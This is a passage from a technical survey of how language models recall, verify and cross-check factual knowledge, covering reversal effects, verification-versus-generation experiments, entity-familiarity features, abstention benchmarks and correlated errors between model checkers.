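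Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons, but reversing it usually did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. The difference almost disappeared when the models chose from four options. In this format, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four.

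Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall, because models can recognise a link that they can't follow backwards from memory. Lin and colleagues' experiments suggest a simpler explanation. When the options include the band Love and Money, the model can start from the band and recall its bassist, the same direction as in the Wikipedia article.

Either explanation is encouraging for verification, but the wrong options are deliberately false, and some are easy to reject. For the reverse question about Love and Money, one of the three wrong options is Friends Again, which appears in the question as the musicians' former band.

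### Thinking as an aid to recall

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for unpopular pages and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. Models trained to think recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

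Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps a model name a bassist. Thinking might make the responses more varied, so that at least one of the eight is right by chance. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might bring up related details that help the model recall the answer.

When they thought, models trained to think were more likely to give a right answer at least once and more likely to give it nearly every time, so more varied responses can't explain their results. The Gemma models, which think only when a prompt asks them to, were more often right at least once but less often right consistently. Thinking seems to have worked for them partly by making their responses more varied.

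To distinguish recall from inference, the researchers compared facts that the models had encoded with facts that they had not. Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts but at most about 20% of the unencoded ones. The researchers favor recall as the explanation, partly because each fact links only two things and needs no chain of reasoning.

This comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. As Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it. Encoded facts may also have been closer to counting as known before the model used thinking. A fact counts as unknown if the model fails any of the four questions, so thinking may have had to correct only one answer for many encoded facts but several for unencoded ones.

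The large gains also seem to contradict Mei and colleagues' finding that more reasoning barely improved accuracy on SimpleQA. But Mei and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort, while Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking. A small amount of thinking might be enough to recover most of the facts that thinking can recover. The question sets also differ. SimpleQA's questions were selected for difficulty, and many of the facts they ask for may be missing from the tested models.

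### Finding an answer to recognise

A self-check can recognise a stored answer only if that answer has been proposed. On 56% of Gekhman and colleagues' questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right, so even a perfect judge could only have rejected them all. Finding the missing answers by sampling more would take a lot of compute.

Thinking can find some of these answers with much less computation. A model that first answered Hinton might list other researchers associated with the prize before checking its answer, and then recognise Sugeno among them. If it recalls Sugeno's name directly while thinking, the improvement comes from generating a better answer on the second attempt, and the model may judge Hinton simply by comparing the two names. A user can also supply a candidate, which gives the model a chance to recognise an answer it would never have produced. But if the prompt contains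 only the question and the answer "Hinton", the model has to find the alternative itself.

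## Rare entities and facts the model never learned

Thinking can help a model recall a fact it has stored, but it can't supply one that the model never learned. Researchers seldom know which facts a model never learned, so they use popularity as a stand-in, assuming that the model's training data contains more about subjects that more people look up.

In 2022, *When Not to Trust Language Models* used the PopQA questions to test whether models are more accurate about popular subjects. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly. The correlation between a right answer and the logarithm of the subject's page views was about 0.4 for GPT-3 and about 0.1 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 was right 19% of the time and a 6-billion-parameter model 15%, so extra size helped mainly with popular subjects. Some of the right answers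 about obscure subjects were probably guesses, since a person's name can suggest their nationality and models asked for a color often answered red.

Newer models have stored many more facts. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest ones had encoded most facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages, though they often failed to recall them. PopQA also tested only whether models could generate answers, so it couldn't show whether a model can check facts too obscure for it to produce.

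### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues tested both abilities in six deployed models: GPT-5.4, two smaller versions of it, and three Gemini 3 models. They chose three kinds of numbers from 2002 to 2024 that differ widely in how much people write about them. Closing values of the S&P 500 share index get wide coverage, NBA basketball scores get less, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers get very little after the draw.

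For each fact, the researchers asked for the value in one query, proposed the true value in another, and proposed a false one in a third. To make the false values, they changed share prices by up to 2%, basketball scores by 1 to 10 points, and two of the five winning lottery numbers by up to 20.

The results fit three levels of exposure. At the lowest level, a model can neither produce a fact nor check it. With more exposure it can check the fact but not reliably produce it, and with enough exposure it can do both. Older events tended to fall in the lower levels. Share prices reached the top level for earlier years than basketball scores did, and lottery numbers did not fully reach it for any year.

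Nobody measured how often these facts appeared in the training data, so the levels of exposure are inferred. The false values also differ in difficulty. A share price that is off by 0.1% is very hard to reject, while an altered lottery number might fall outside the game's range, which a model could notice without knowing the result. Comparing different years of the same dataset avoids most of this difference in difficulty.

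### Enough exposure for both tasks

Both model families were more than 90% accurate on share prices, which leaves few errors for a self-check to catch. But models can still confuse well-covered facts with closely related ones.

Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song held a particular rank in a particular week on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of songs in the US. Some false statements named a random song from the top 10, while others named the song that held the same rank one, three or five weeks earlier or later. The models rejected songs from neighboring weeks less often than random songs, especially when the gap was only one week. After adjusting for the year and the number of weeks, the odds of rejection were about 42% lower for GPT-5.4 and 37% lower for Gemini 3 Flash. With a 42% reduction in the odds, a model that rejects 80% of random songs would reject about 70%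 of songs from neighboring weeks.

The researchers see this as a sign of the "multi-verse" state, in which a model still accepts an outdated answer. But a song that was third last week is probably still near third place, so a model with only an approximate memory of the chart would make the same mistake. GPT-5.4's errors leaned toward past weeks, which fits the researchers' explanation, while Gemini 3 Flash's were roughly symmetric, which fits approximate memory better. Under either explanation, near misses are harder to reject than random falsehoods, and a model's own wrong answers are likely to be near misses.

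### Enough exposure to verify but not to generate

Davidson and colleagues illustrate the middle level with an example in which Alice and Bob remember different final scores for a 2013 NBA game, and Alice is right. On games from this period, GPT-5.4 produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time, with margins of error of 5 to 7 points. If Alice and Bob ask it to judge their scores separately, and the two verdicts are independent, multiplying the rates for true and altered scores gives the chance of each pair of verdicts.

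| Alice's true score | Bob's false score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Rejected | 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4% |
| Rejected | Accepted | 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% |
| Accepted | Accepted | 0.80 × 0.12 = 9.6% |
| Rejected | Rejected | 0.20 × 0.88 = 17.6% |

The model accepts only Alice's score about 70% of the time, only Bob's 2.4% of the time, both about 10% of the time, and neither 17.6% of the time. When it accepts exactly one score, it accepts Alice's about 97% of the time.

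The verdicts may not be independent, because the same model judges two claims about the same game. Whether or not they are, the acceptance rates of 80% and 12% mean that Alice's chance of winning alone is between 68% and 80%, and Bob's is between 0% and 12%.

The 12% acceptance rate in this example also depends on how Bob got his score. The researchers made the false scores by altering true ones at random. If Bob had instead got his score from GPT-5.4, the model might accept it far more often.

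A random guess at an exact score would almost never be right, so answering correctly half the time shows considerable knowledge, though the researchers compare it to a coin flip. It is fairer to use both methods to settle the dispute. If the model is asked for the score, its answer matches Alice's correct one half the time and almost never matches Bob's, so flipping a coin in the remaining cases would pick Alice 75% of the time. If the model judges both claims, and a coin flip settles the cases where it accepts both or neither, the result is Alice 84% of the time, whether or not the verdicts are independent. Verification still does better, but by 9 points instead of the 34 points between 50% and 84%.

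### Smaller models and more reasoning

The next table averages the results over the three datasets, with all models set to low reasoning effort.

| Model | Right when generating | True values accepted | False values rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 83% |
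| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 67% |

Davidson and colleagues report that the gap between verification and generation is wider in smaller models. Measured as balanced accuracy minus generation accuracy, it grows from 28 points for GPT-5.4 to 39 for Nano, and from 18 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 31 for Flash Lite. The smaller models are also worse at verification, and their gaps are wider only because their generation accuracy falls even faster. Nano has the widest gap, but its verdicts are less accurate than random guessing.

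The smaller Gemini models were somewhat worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro at accepting true values and much worse at rejecting false ones. Flash Lite accepted nearly as many true values as Pro, but its rejection rate for false values was 27 percentage points lower. If a user gives Flash Lite a false claim about an obscure event, there is therefore a considerable chance that it will say the claim is true.

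Raising reasoning effort from low to medium didn't help much. It changed generation accuracy by at most one percentage point in any model, and mostly affected how readily the models accepted claims. GPT-5.4 Mini's acceptance of true values rose from 71% to 91%, but its rejection of false ones fell from 54% to 43%. Flash Lite accepted fewer true values and rejected more false ones. Like Mei and colleagues, the researchers compared levels of effort but did not compare reasoning with no reasoning.

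### Too little exposure for either task

No rule connects a lottery draw's date to its winning numbers, so old draws are close to the purely arbitrary facts in the theory behind the singleton rate. The three Gemini models produced almost no correct numbers for draws before 2010. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to decline these questions, while the two smaller models never declined and gave wrong numbers.

GPT-5.4 Nano sensibly declined most of the questions about less-covered facts, since it could answer almost none of them. But when judging claims, it and the other five models always gave a verdict, perhaps because the researchers asked for true or false. Nano accepted 71% of false values and only 49% of true ones. This may be because it tends to reply "False" even when asked whether a statement is incorrect, as it was in at least some of the questions.

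Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows how a model that doesn't know a fact can still judge it by guessing who is asking and why. In one case it assumed that statements in such prompts usually match the dataset they came from, so it accepted the lottery numbers. In another it reasoned that such specific numbers were probably made up to test for hallucination, and answered "False".

Knowing that one doesn't know a fact is different from knowing that a claim about it is false. A model needs conflicting information, such as the actual winning numbers or a rule of the game, to establish that a claimed set of lottery numbers is false. It only needs some sign that the draw is unfamiliar to recognize that it can't judge the claim.

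As with the unknown birthdays, this sign can be enough for a self-check, because a model that rejects all its guesses about unfamiliar draws will nearly always be right. But it will also reject the real winning numbers if someone supplies them, when the right reply would be that it can't tell.

### How a model detects an unfamiliar name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this kind of sign inside the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if a model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

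Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the best of them separated the two for all four types of entity. For example, a feature for known names was active on the real film title *12 Angry Men*, and one for unknown names was active on the invented title *20 Angry Men*. The features for unknown names were also active more often on titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

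To test whether these features affect behavior, the researchers changed a model's activations $x$ by adding a multiple of a feature's direction $d$:

$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d.$$

When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities and also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-name feature. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

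The features came from the base model, which had not yet been tuned to decline questions. Tuning therefore seems to have used a distinction the model had already learned from predicting text.

The unknown-name signal may also interfere with recall. When the model answers a question about a person, some parts of it retrieve facts from the position of the person's name. These parts attended less to unfamiliar names, and strengthening the signal made them attend less to familiar names too.

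The signal had much less influence when the model had to state whether it knew a name. Ferrando and colleagues asked questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." The model leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening the features changed its answers only slightly. A model can therefore use a signal of ignorance when deciding whether to answer a question, but largely fail to use it when asked directly whether it knows a name. GPT-5.4 Nano's behavior fits this pattern, though nobody has tested whether it has the same cause.

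The researchers also found a separate feature related to uncertainty. On questions the small chat model tried to answer, this feature distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. They measured it before the model began answering, so, like P(IK), it scores the question rather than any particular answer.

### When a familiar name leads to a false answer

In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku on their Transformer Circuits Thread. Given a sentence to continue about the sport played by Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model filled in "pickleball", but when it answered as an assistant, it replied that it could find no definitive record of him.

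The researchers traced this refusal to "can't answer" features, which are active by default whenever the model responds to a user. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When a question mentions a familiar name, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model replies "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays.

Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified". But activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make it decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity, so this mechanism is probably only part of the explanation.

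The refusal mechanism can fail when the model knows the name but not the answer. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined to answer. In Karpathy's case, some "known answer" features were weakly active and helped to suppress the refusal. Inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline.

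The Transformer Circuits Thread article leaves open whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows. The model may just be guessing what it knows from how familiar the names are. This guess would be reasonable for most questions about Michael Jordan, but poor for those about obscure details of a famous person's life.

The same weakness could affect a self-check. If the model treats familiarity as evidence of knowledge, a famous name such as Hinton in the proposed answer could make it more likely to give a verdict. This is a conjecture, because the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku tested only whether the model answered questions.

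### Declining to answer obscure questions

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested how well models avoid answering questions when they don't know the answer. The benchmark has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models had no tools, and the instructions told them to answer only if confident. If $c$ answers are correct, $p$ partly correct and $i$ incorrect, and the model declines $a$ questions, then

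$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, not by the number of answers it gave. The table shows results per 100 questions. The first four rows are from November 2025, and the last row is for a model that Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, had tested on the same version by September 2026. The numbers of wrong answers, and the hallucination rates for Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, are approximations calculated from the published scores.

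| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest hallucination rate of the five, but only about 42% of its definite answers were right, slightly less than GPT-5's share. It declined many questions, but it also knew far fewer answers. Claude Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 4.1 because it knew many more right ones, but on the questions it couldn't answer correctly, it was more likely than Opus 4.1 to give a wrong answer instead of declining.

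A newer version of the benchmark shows that a model can be both knowledgeable and cautious. Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores can't be compared with earlier ones. Gemini 4 Carbon led with an index of 54 and had a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that about 59% of its responses were right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but about 22% of its responses were wrong.

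Carbon gave a partly right answer or none on about 37% of the questions. Unless it knows much more than any other model on the list, it would have got most of those questions wrong. This is good evidence that a leading model can recognize much of what it doesn't know as it answers. The change within the Gemini family is also large. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate of 88% on the original version, with 54% of its answers right.

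A refusal doesn't show whether the model never learned the fact or failed to recall it. Testing only facts that models have probably seen helps narrow this down. The closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) does this by requiring Wikipedia to support every answer, so failed recall is a more likely explanation for a failure there than for one on an obscure professional question.

A model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining more often. Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate on the original version, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that probably declined nearly everything. *KGHaluBench* (2026) gives a more useful comparison between two models that each described 38.8% of entities correctly. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on 30% of entities and Gemma 2 9B on 59%, because Llama declined about 31% and Gemma only 3%. Llama may still have declined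 some questions it could have answered correctly.

*Know2Guess* (2026) tests models on questions they should answer and questions they should decline. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Llama 3 8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have declined. Qwen3.5-9B did best overall, declining 92% of the questions it should have declined and only 6% of those it should have answered.

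However, Qwen3.5-9B correctly answered only 48% of the questions it should have answered. It declined 6% of them, and neither declined nor answered correctly on about 46%. It usually recognized questions that called for a refusal, but rarely recognized that its answer to an ordinary question was wrong.

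## Checking with the same model or a different one

A model that has answered "Hinton" to the question about the 2010 award can check that answer itself, or a different model can check it. The first model may have information about its own uncertainty. For example, if it would have answered "Sugeno" on half of its attempts, a different model can't infer that from the single name "Hinton". But the first model also has the association that produced the mistake. The second model may have stored the right name, although it probably learned from much of the same text and may have picked up the same association.

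### What a second opinion adds

The earlier checker accepts 48 of 60 right answers and 16 of 40 wrong ones, so 75% of the answers it accepts are right. If a second checker with the same rates judges the same answers and the user keeps only those that both accept, the benefit depends on how much the two checkers' mistakes overlap.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a measure of this overlap called error consistency:

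$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items on which the two checkers are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. In the example, each checker gives 72 correct verdicts out of 100, so $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.72^2 + 0.28^2$, or about 0.60.

| Second checker's mistakes | Right answers both accept | Wrong answers both accept | Accuracy among accepted | $k$ |
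|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first's | 38.4 | 6.4 | 86% | 0.05 |
| Mostly the same | 42 | 12 | 78% | 0.50 |
| Identical | 48 | 16 | 75% | 1 |

An independent second checker raises accuracy by 11 points. In the middle row, the second checker is just as good on its own, but it accepts 12 of the 16 wrong answers that the first one accepted, so accuracy rises by only 3 points.

In the first row, $k$ is slightly above zero because both checkers do worse on wrong answers than on right ones, even though neither checker's verdict on an answer depends on the other's. Two checkers can therefore look correlated just because the same items are hard for both.

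### Whether a model can predict itself better than others can

If a model has special access to its own knowledge, it should predict its own successes better than another model can. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with the two 12-billion-parameter models from their comparison of P(IK) scores. One was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single copy mixed with lower-quality web text. The researchers trained each model to predict which TriviaQA questions it could answer and, separately, which ones the other could answer. The table shows the AUROC of these predictions.

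| Model making the prediction | Predicting the first model | Predicting the second model |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Second model | 0.863 | 0.872 |

The second model predicted its own success better than the first model did, but both predicted the first model's success equally well. The average AUROC was 0.868 when models predicted themselves and 0.855 when they predicted each other. The results were similar on questions that only one of the models could answer. Kadavath and colleagues call the evidence mixed but encouraging. It suggests that models have some self-knowledge, but also that a model given a record of another model's past successes can predict new ones almost as well as the other model itself can.

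Later work with probes gives mixed evidence. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that a model's activations contain information about its answers that an outsider can't get from its text. But Xi and colleagues' probe only matched a majority vote among the model's answers, which an outsider can collect by asking the same question several times.

A model may also fail to use its internal information when asked for a judgment. Gemma mostly failed to use it when Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it knew a name. Semantic entropy, which an outsider can compute from sampled answers, predicted errors better than the models' own P(True) scores.

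There is also some evidence that models are unusually poor at judging their own answers. Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size compute P(True) for answers sampled from models of every size. Larger models were better judges, and answers from smaller models were always easier to classify, so a large model judged a small model's answers more accurately than its own.

How hard the answers were to judge depended on the size of the model that wrote them. Judges of every size had more trouble with larger models' answers, so the smallest model found its own answers easier to judge than those of the larger models. This doesn't show that a model has particular trouble with its own answers. A fairer test of whether ownership matters would compare how well a model judges its own answers with how well it judges those of a different model that is equally accurate.

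Some of the effect may also come from differences in how hard the questions are. A small model probably gets only the easiest ones right, so a judge could tell its right answers from its wrong ones partly by recognising which questions are easy.

### Cross-examination

A checker can also question the model that made a claim before giving a verdict. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) bases such a method on the cross-examination of witnesses in court. An examiner model receives the claim and writes questions about it, and the model that made the claim answers them, without either model looking anything up. The examiner can write follow-up questions before it decides whether the claim is correct.

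In one example, a model claims that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. When the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the model answers Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejects the original claim.

Cohen and colleagues had ChatGPT and GPT-3 each examine their own claims, with separate prompts for examiner and examinee. They also had ChatGPT examine claims by LLaMA 7B, a smaller model. They used 1,000 questions from each of four question sets. The table shows the TriviaQA results when a claim counted as rejected only if at least two of three examinations rejected it. The last three columns are calculated from the precision, recall and base rates in the paper.

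| Claims by | Examiner | Right before the check | Right claims accepted | Wrong claims rejected | Accuracy among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 77% | 96% | 81% | 94% |
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 74% | 95% | 72% | 91% |
| LLaMA 7B | ChatGPT | 48% | 80% | 77% | 76% |

These are strong results for self-checks. When the researchers just asked ChatGPT whether it was sure, it withdrew only 18% of its wrong claims. However, in about 60% of the examinations they read closely, the examiner asked the original question again in different words. Much of the benefit could therefore come from comparing repeated answers, as semantic entropy does. The paper compares cross-examination with several other methods, but not with sampling several answers to the same question and measuring their agreement.

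The last row is a poor test of a stronger checker. ChatGPT wrote the questions, but LLaMA answered them, so the evidence came mostly from the weaker model. A stronger model that relied on its own stored facts might catch more of LLaMA's errors.

Cohen and colleagues also asked ChatGPT and GPT-3 to write false answers on purpose. Some were absurd, such as the claim that Fontenay is in Antarctica. On TriviaQA, the examiners rejected more than 98% of the deliberate errors, compared with 81% of ChatGPT's real mistakes and 72% of GPT-3's. The deliberate errors were easier to reject in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set.

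Cross-examination fails when a model's false answers support one another. In one case, a model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six) and gave the same number when the examiner asked. The model gave at least one false reply in about 80% of the examinations where the examiner accepted a false claim, but in only about half of those where the examiner caught one. A different model could help if it has not learned the same false facts.

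### Mistakes that different models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used responses from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On HELM, which had 71 models and four options per question, two models guessing independently among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time. The models on HELM agreed 60% of the time. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

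More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend using a version of error consistency that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the models' probabilities. If the trend continues, better models will be better checkers, but getting a second opinion from another model will help less.

Some of this agreement may have other causes. Some wrong options are usually more tempting than others, so even people who had learned from different textbooks would often choose the same one. Errors in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share mistakes, because they would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. These errors would make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes of more accurate models, which could partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy.

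*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, out of more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most common one. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. Shared misconceptions or errors in the answer key could explain the questions where all the models chose the same wrong answer, but not those where their answers varied widely.

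Polling many models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper attributes this gap to correlated errors, but a vote that counts weak and strong models equally could do worse than the best model even if their errors were uncorrelated.

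At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes to mean that the models collectively know the answers. But if the questions had four options, at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right on 98.7% of them.

### How GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash disagree

Davidson and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. Gemini was more accurate overall. When the models disagreed and one was right, it was GPT-5.4 in 14.9% of cases for generated answers, 32.2% for true statements and 28.6% for false ones, averaged over the three kinds of facts. GPT-5.4 could therefore usefully supplement Gemini when checking statements, but much less so when producing answers.

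The next table shows the results for true statements. The first two columns of percentages follow from the disagreement rates in the paper.

| True statements about | Only GPT-5.4 right | Only Gemini right | Both wrong | Both wrong, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 2.3% | 6.7% | 0.4% | 2.26 times |
| Basketball scores | 7.7% | 14.5% | 2.4% | 1.42 times |
| Lottery numbers | 13.1% | 21.9% | 8.2% | 1.28 times |

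Gemini rejected about 10% of the true basketball scores, and GPT-5.4 accepted roughly three-quarters of those. Checking with GPT-5.4 could therefore have corrected most of these mistakes, if the user could tell which model was right.

The models shared more of their mistakes on false statements, and these mistakes matter more for catching hallucinations. Both models accepted the same 3.0% of false share prices, 17.2% of false basketball scores and 40.2% of false lottery numbers. For share prices, this was 3.32 times the rate expected by chance. Averaged over the three kinds of facts, Gemini accepted about 25% of false values and both models accepted about 20%, so GPT-5.4 accepted about four-fifths of the falsehoods that Gemini did. Much of this overlap comes from the lottery numbers, which neither model knew well.

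A yes/no test can't show why two models make the same mistake. Any model might accept a share price that is only slightly off, and both models do worse on older events, which makes their errors coincide even if they share no false beliefs. The models also judged statements that the researchers supplied, so the results don't show how well either model would catch mistakes in statements the other wrote.

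### Preference for a model's own style

A model that checks its own answers may approve too many of them because it prefers its own style of writing, or because it has learned the falsehoods that led to its wrong answers. Rewriting an answer in neutral words could remove the preference for style, but the model would still accept a falsehood it had learned.

Research on models as judges has mostly raised the concern that they favor their own text, and Goel and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery and others as evidence of this. Song and colleagues found that models grading their own maths solutions from 1 to 10 gave 10 more often than any other score. They describe this as self-bias, but a model that grades all solutions generously would produce the same pattern. A test of self-bias also needs to show how the model grades equally good solutions by others. Davidson and colleagues mention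 earlier work in which models preferred the outputs of stronger models to their own, so self-preference has limits.

Goel and colleagues tested whether switching to a different judge avoids the problem. Nine models, using only their own knowledge, judged free-text answers that 39 models gave to MMLU-Pro questions. To measure how similar each pair of models was, the researchers compared their choices on multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

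Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions, with 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. More accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges, but similarity still correlated with the judges' scores after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

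Shared mistakes are a plausible explanation, because this measure of similarity depends on which options the models chose, not on how they wrote. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer will tend to approve it. But related models also tend to write alike, so style may explain part of the effect.

Short factual answers leave little room for style. "Geoffrey Hinton", for example, is the same text whichever model wrote it. If a model approves "Hinton" too readily, the cause is probably the same misleading association that led it to generate the name.

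### Stronger, weaker and equal checkers

Song and colleagues had each Llama-2 and Qwen-2 model filter its own answers and those of other models. With the other model held fixed, the gain from filtering rose with the verifier's capacity and fell as the generator became more capable, because the generator's remaining errors were harder to detect. Filtering a larger model's answers with a small model did not reliably improve them.

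This comparison probably used maths problems, like the experiments around it, though the paper doesn't name the task. The same pattern seems likely for facts, but for a different reason. A larger model has usually stored more facts, so it can reject some wrong answers that a smaller model can't recognise as wrong.

A simple example shows why it matters which model checks which. Suppose the checker answers each question itself and accepts the other model's answer only if the two match. Suppose also that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on the HELM leaderboard. In the first and last rows below, the weaker model is right on 60 of 100 questions and the stronger one on 90, including all of those 60. In the middle row, each model is right on 75 questions, and both are right on 65 of them.

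| Who checks whom | Right before the check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger checks weaker | 60 | 60 | 6 | 91% |
| Equal checks equal | 75 | 65 | 9 | 88% |
| Weaker checks stronger | 90 | 60 | 6 | 91% |

The stronger checker raises accuracy by 31 points without rejecting any right answers. The weaker one raises it by only 1 point and rejects 30 right answers, because it lacks the information to confirm them. A checker as strong as the answering model raises accuracy by 13 points and rejects 10 right answers.

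The example also shows the same bias that Kim and colleagues found when they graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key. The checker accepts 66 answers in both the first and last rows, but the weaker model got 60 right and the stronger one got 90. The checker would therefore overrate the weaker model and underrate the stronger one.

Davidson and colleagues found that, within a model family, the stronger model can produce nearly all the facts that the weaker one can. GPT-5.4 missed only 7.1% of the facts that GPT-5.4 Mini produced correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only 5.8% of those that Gemini 3 Flash produced correctly. A smaller model from the same family is therefore unlikely to supply an answer that the larger one lacks. It might still be a useful checker, because models can often verify facts that they can't produce.

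A weaker model from another family may be more useful. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels written by weaker ones and found that the strong models gained more on tasks where the two models differed more. The weaker model's different knowledge apparently made up for some of its mistakes. But the study tested training, so it doesn't show that a weaker model can pick out a stronger one's false answers.

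Someone with access to a stronger model may do better to ask it the questions directly than to use it as a checker. In the example, the stronger model would answer 90 of the 100 questions correctly, while using it to check the weaker model gives 66 accepted answers, of which 60 are right. Checking makes more sense if the stronger model verifies facts better than it produces them, or if a verdict costs less than an answer.

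A stronger model can also approve wrong answers. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 7B on its own maths solutions, keeping only those that the 72-billion-parameter version accepted. The smaller model's solutions became less varied, and on some questions it settled on wrong answers that the larger model approved. The solutions did not lose variety when the researchers filtered them with an answer key instead.

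A user who already has one of the best models can realistically check it only with a model of similar strength, and choosing one from another company helps less than they might hope. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies, after adjusting for accuracy.

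## What happens when self-checks are used to filter or revise answers

A system can withhold or replace an answer that fails a check, whichever model did the checking. If a model answers "Hinton" to the question about the 2010 award and then judges that answer doubtful, it can withhold the answer without knowing the right one. To replace it, the model has to find the right name, which it may not have stored.

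### Withholding an answer and replacing it

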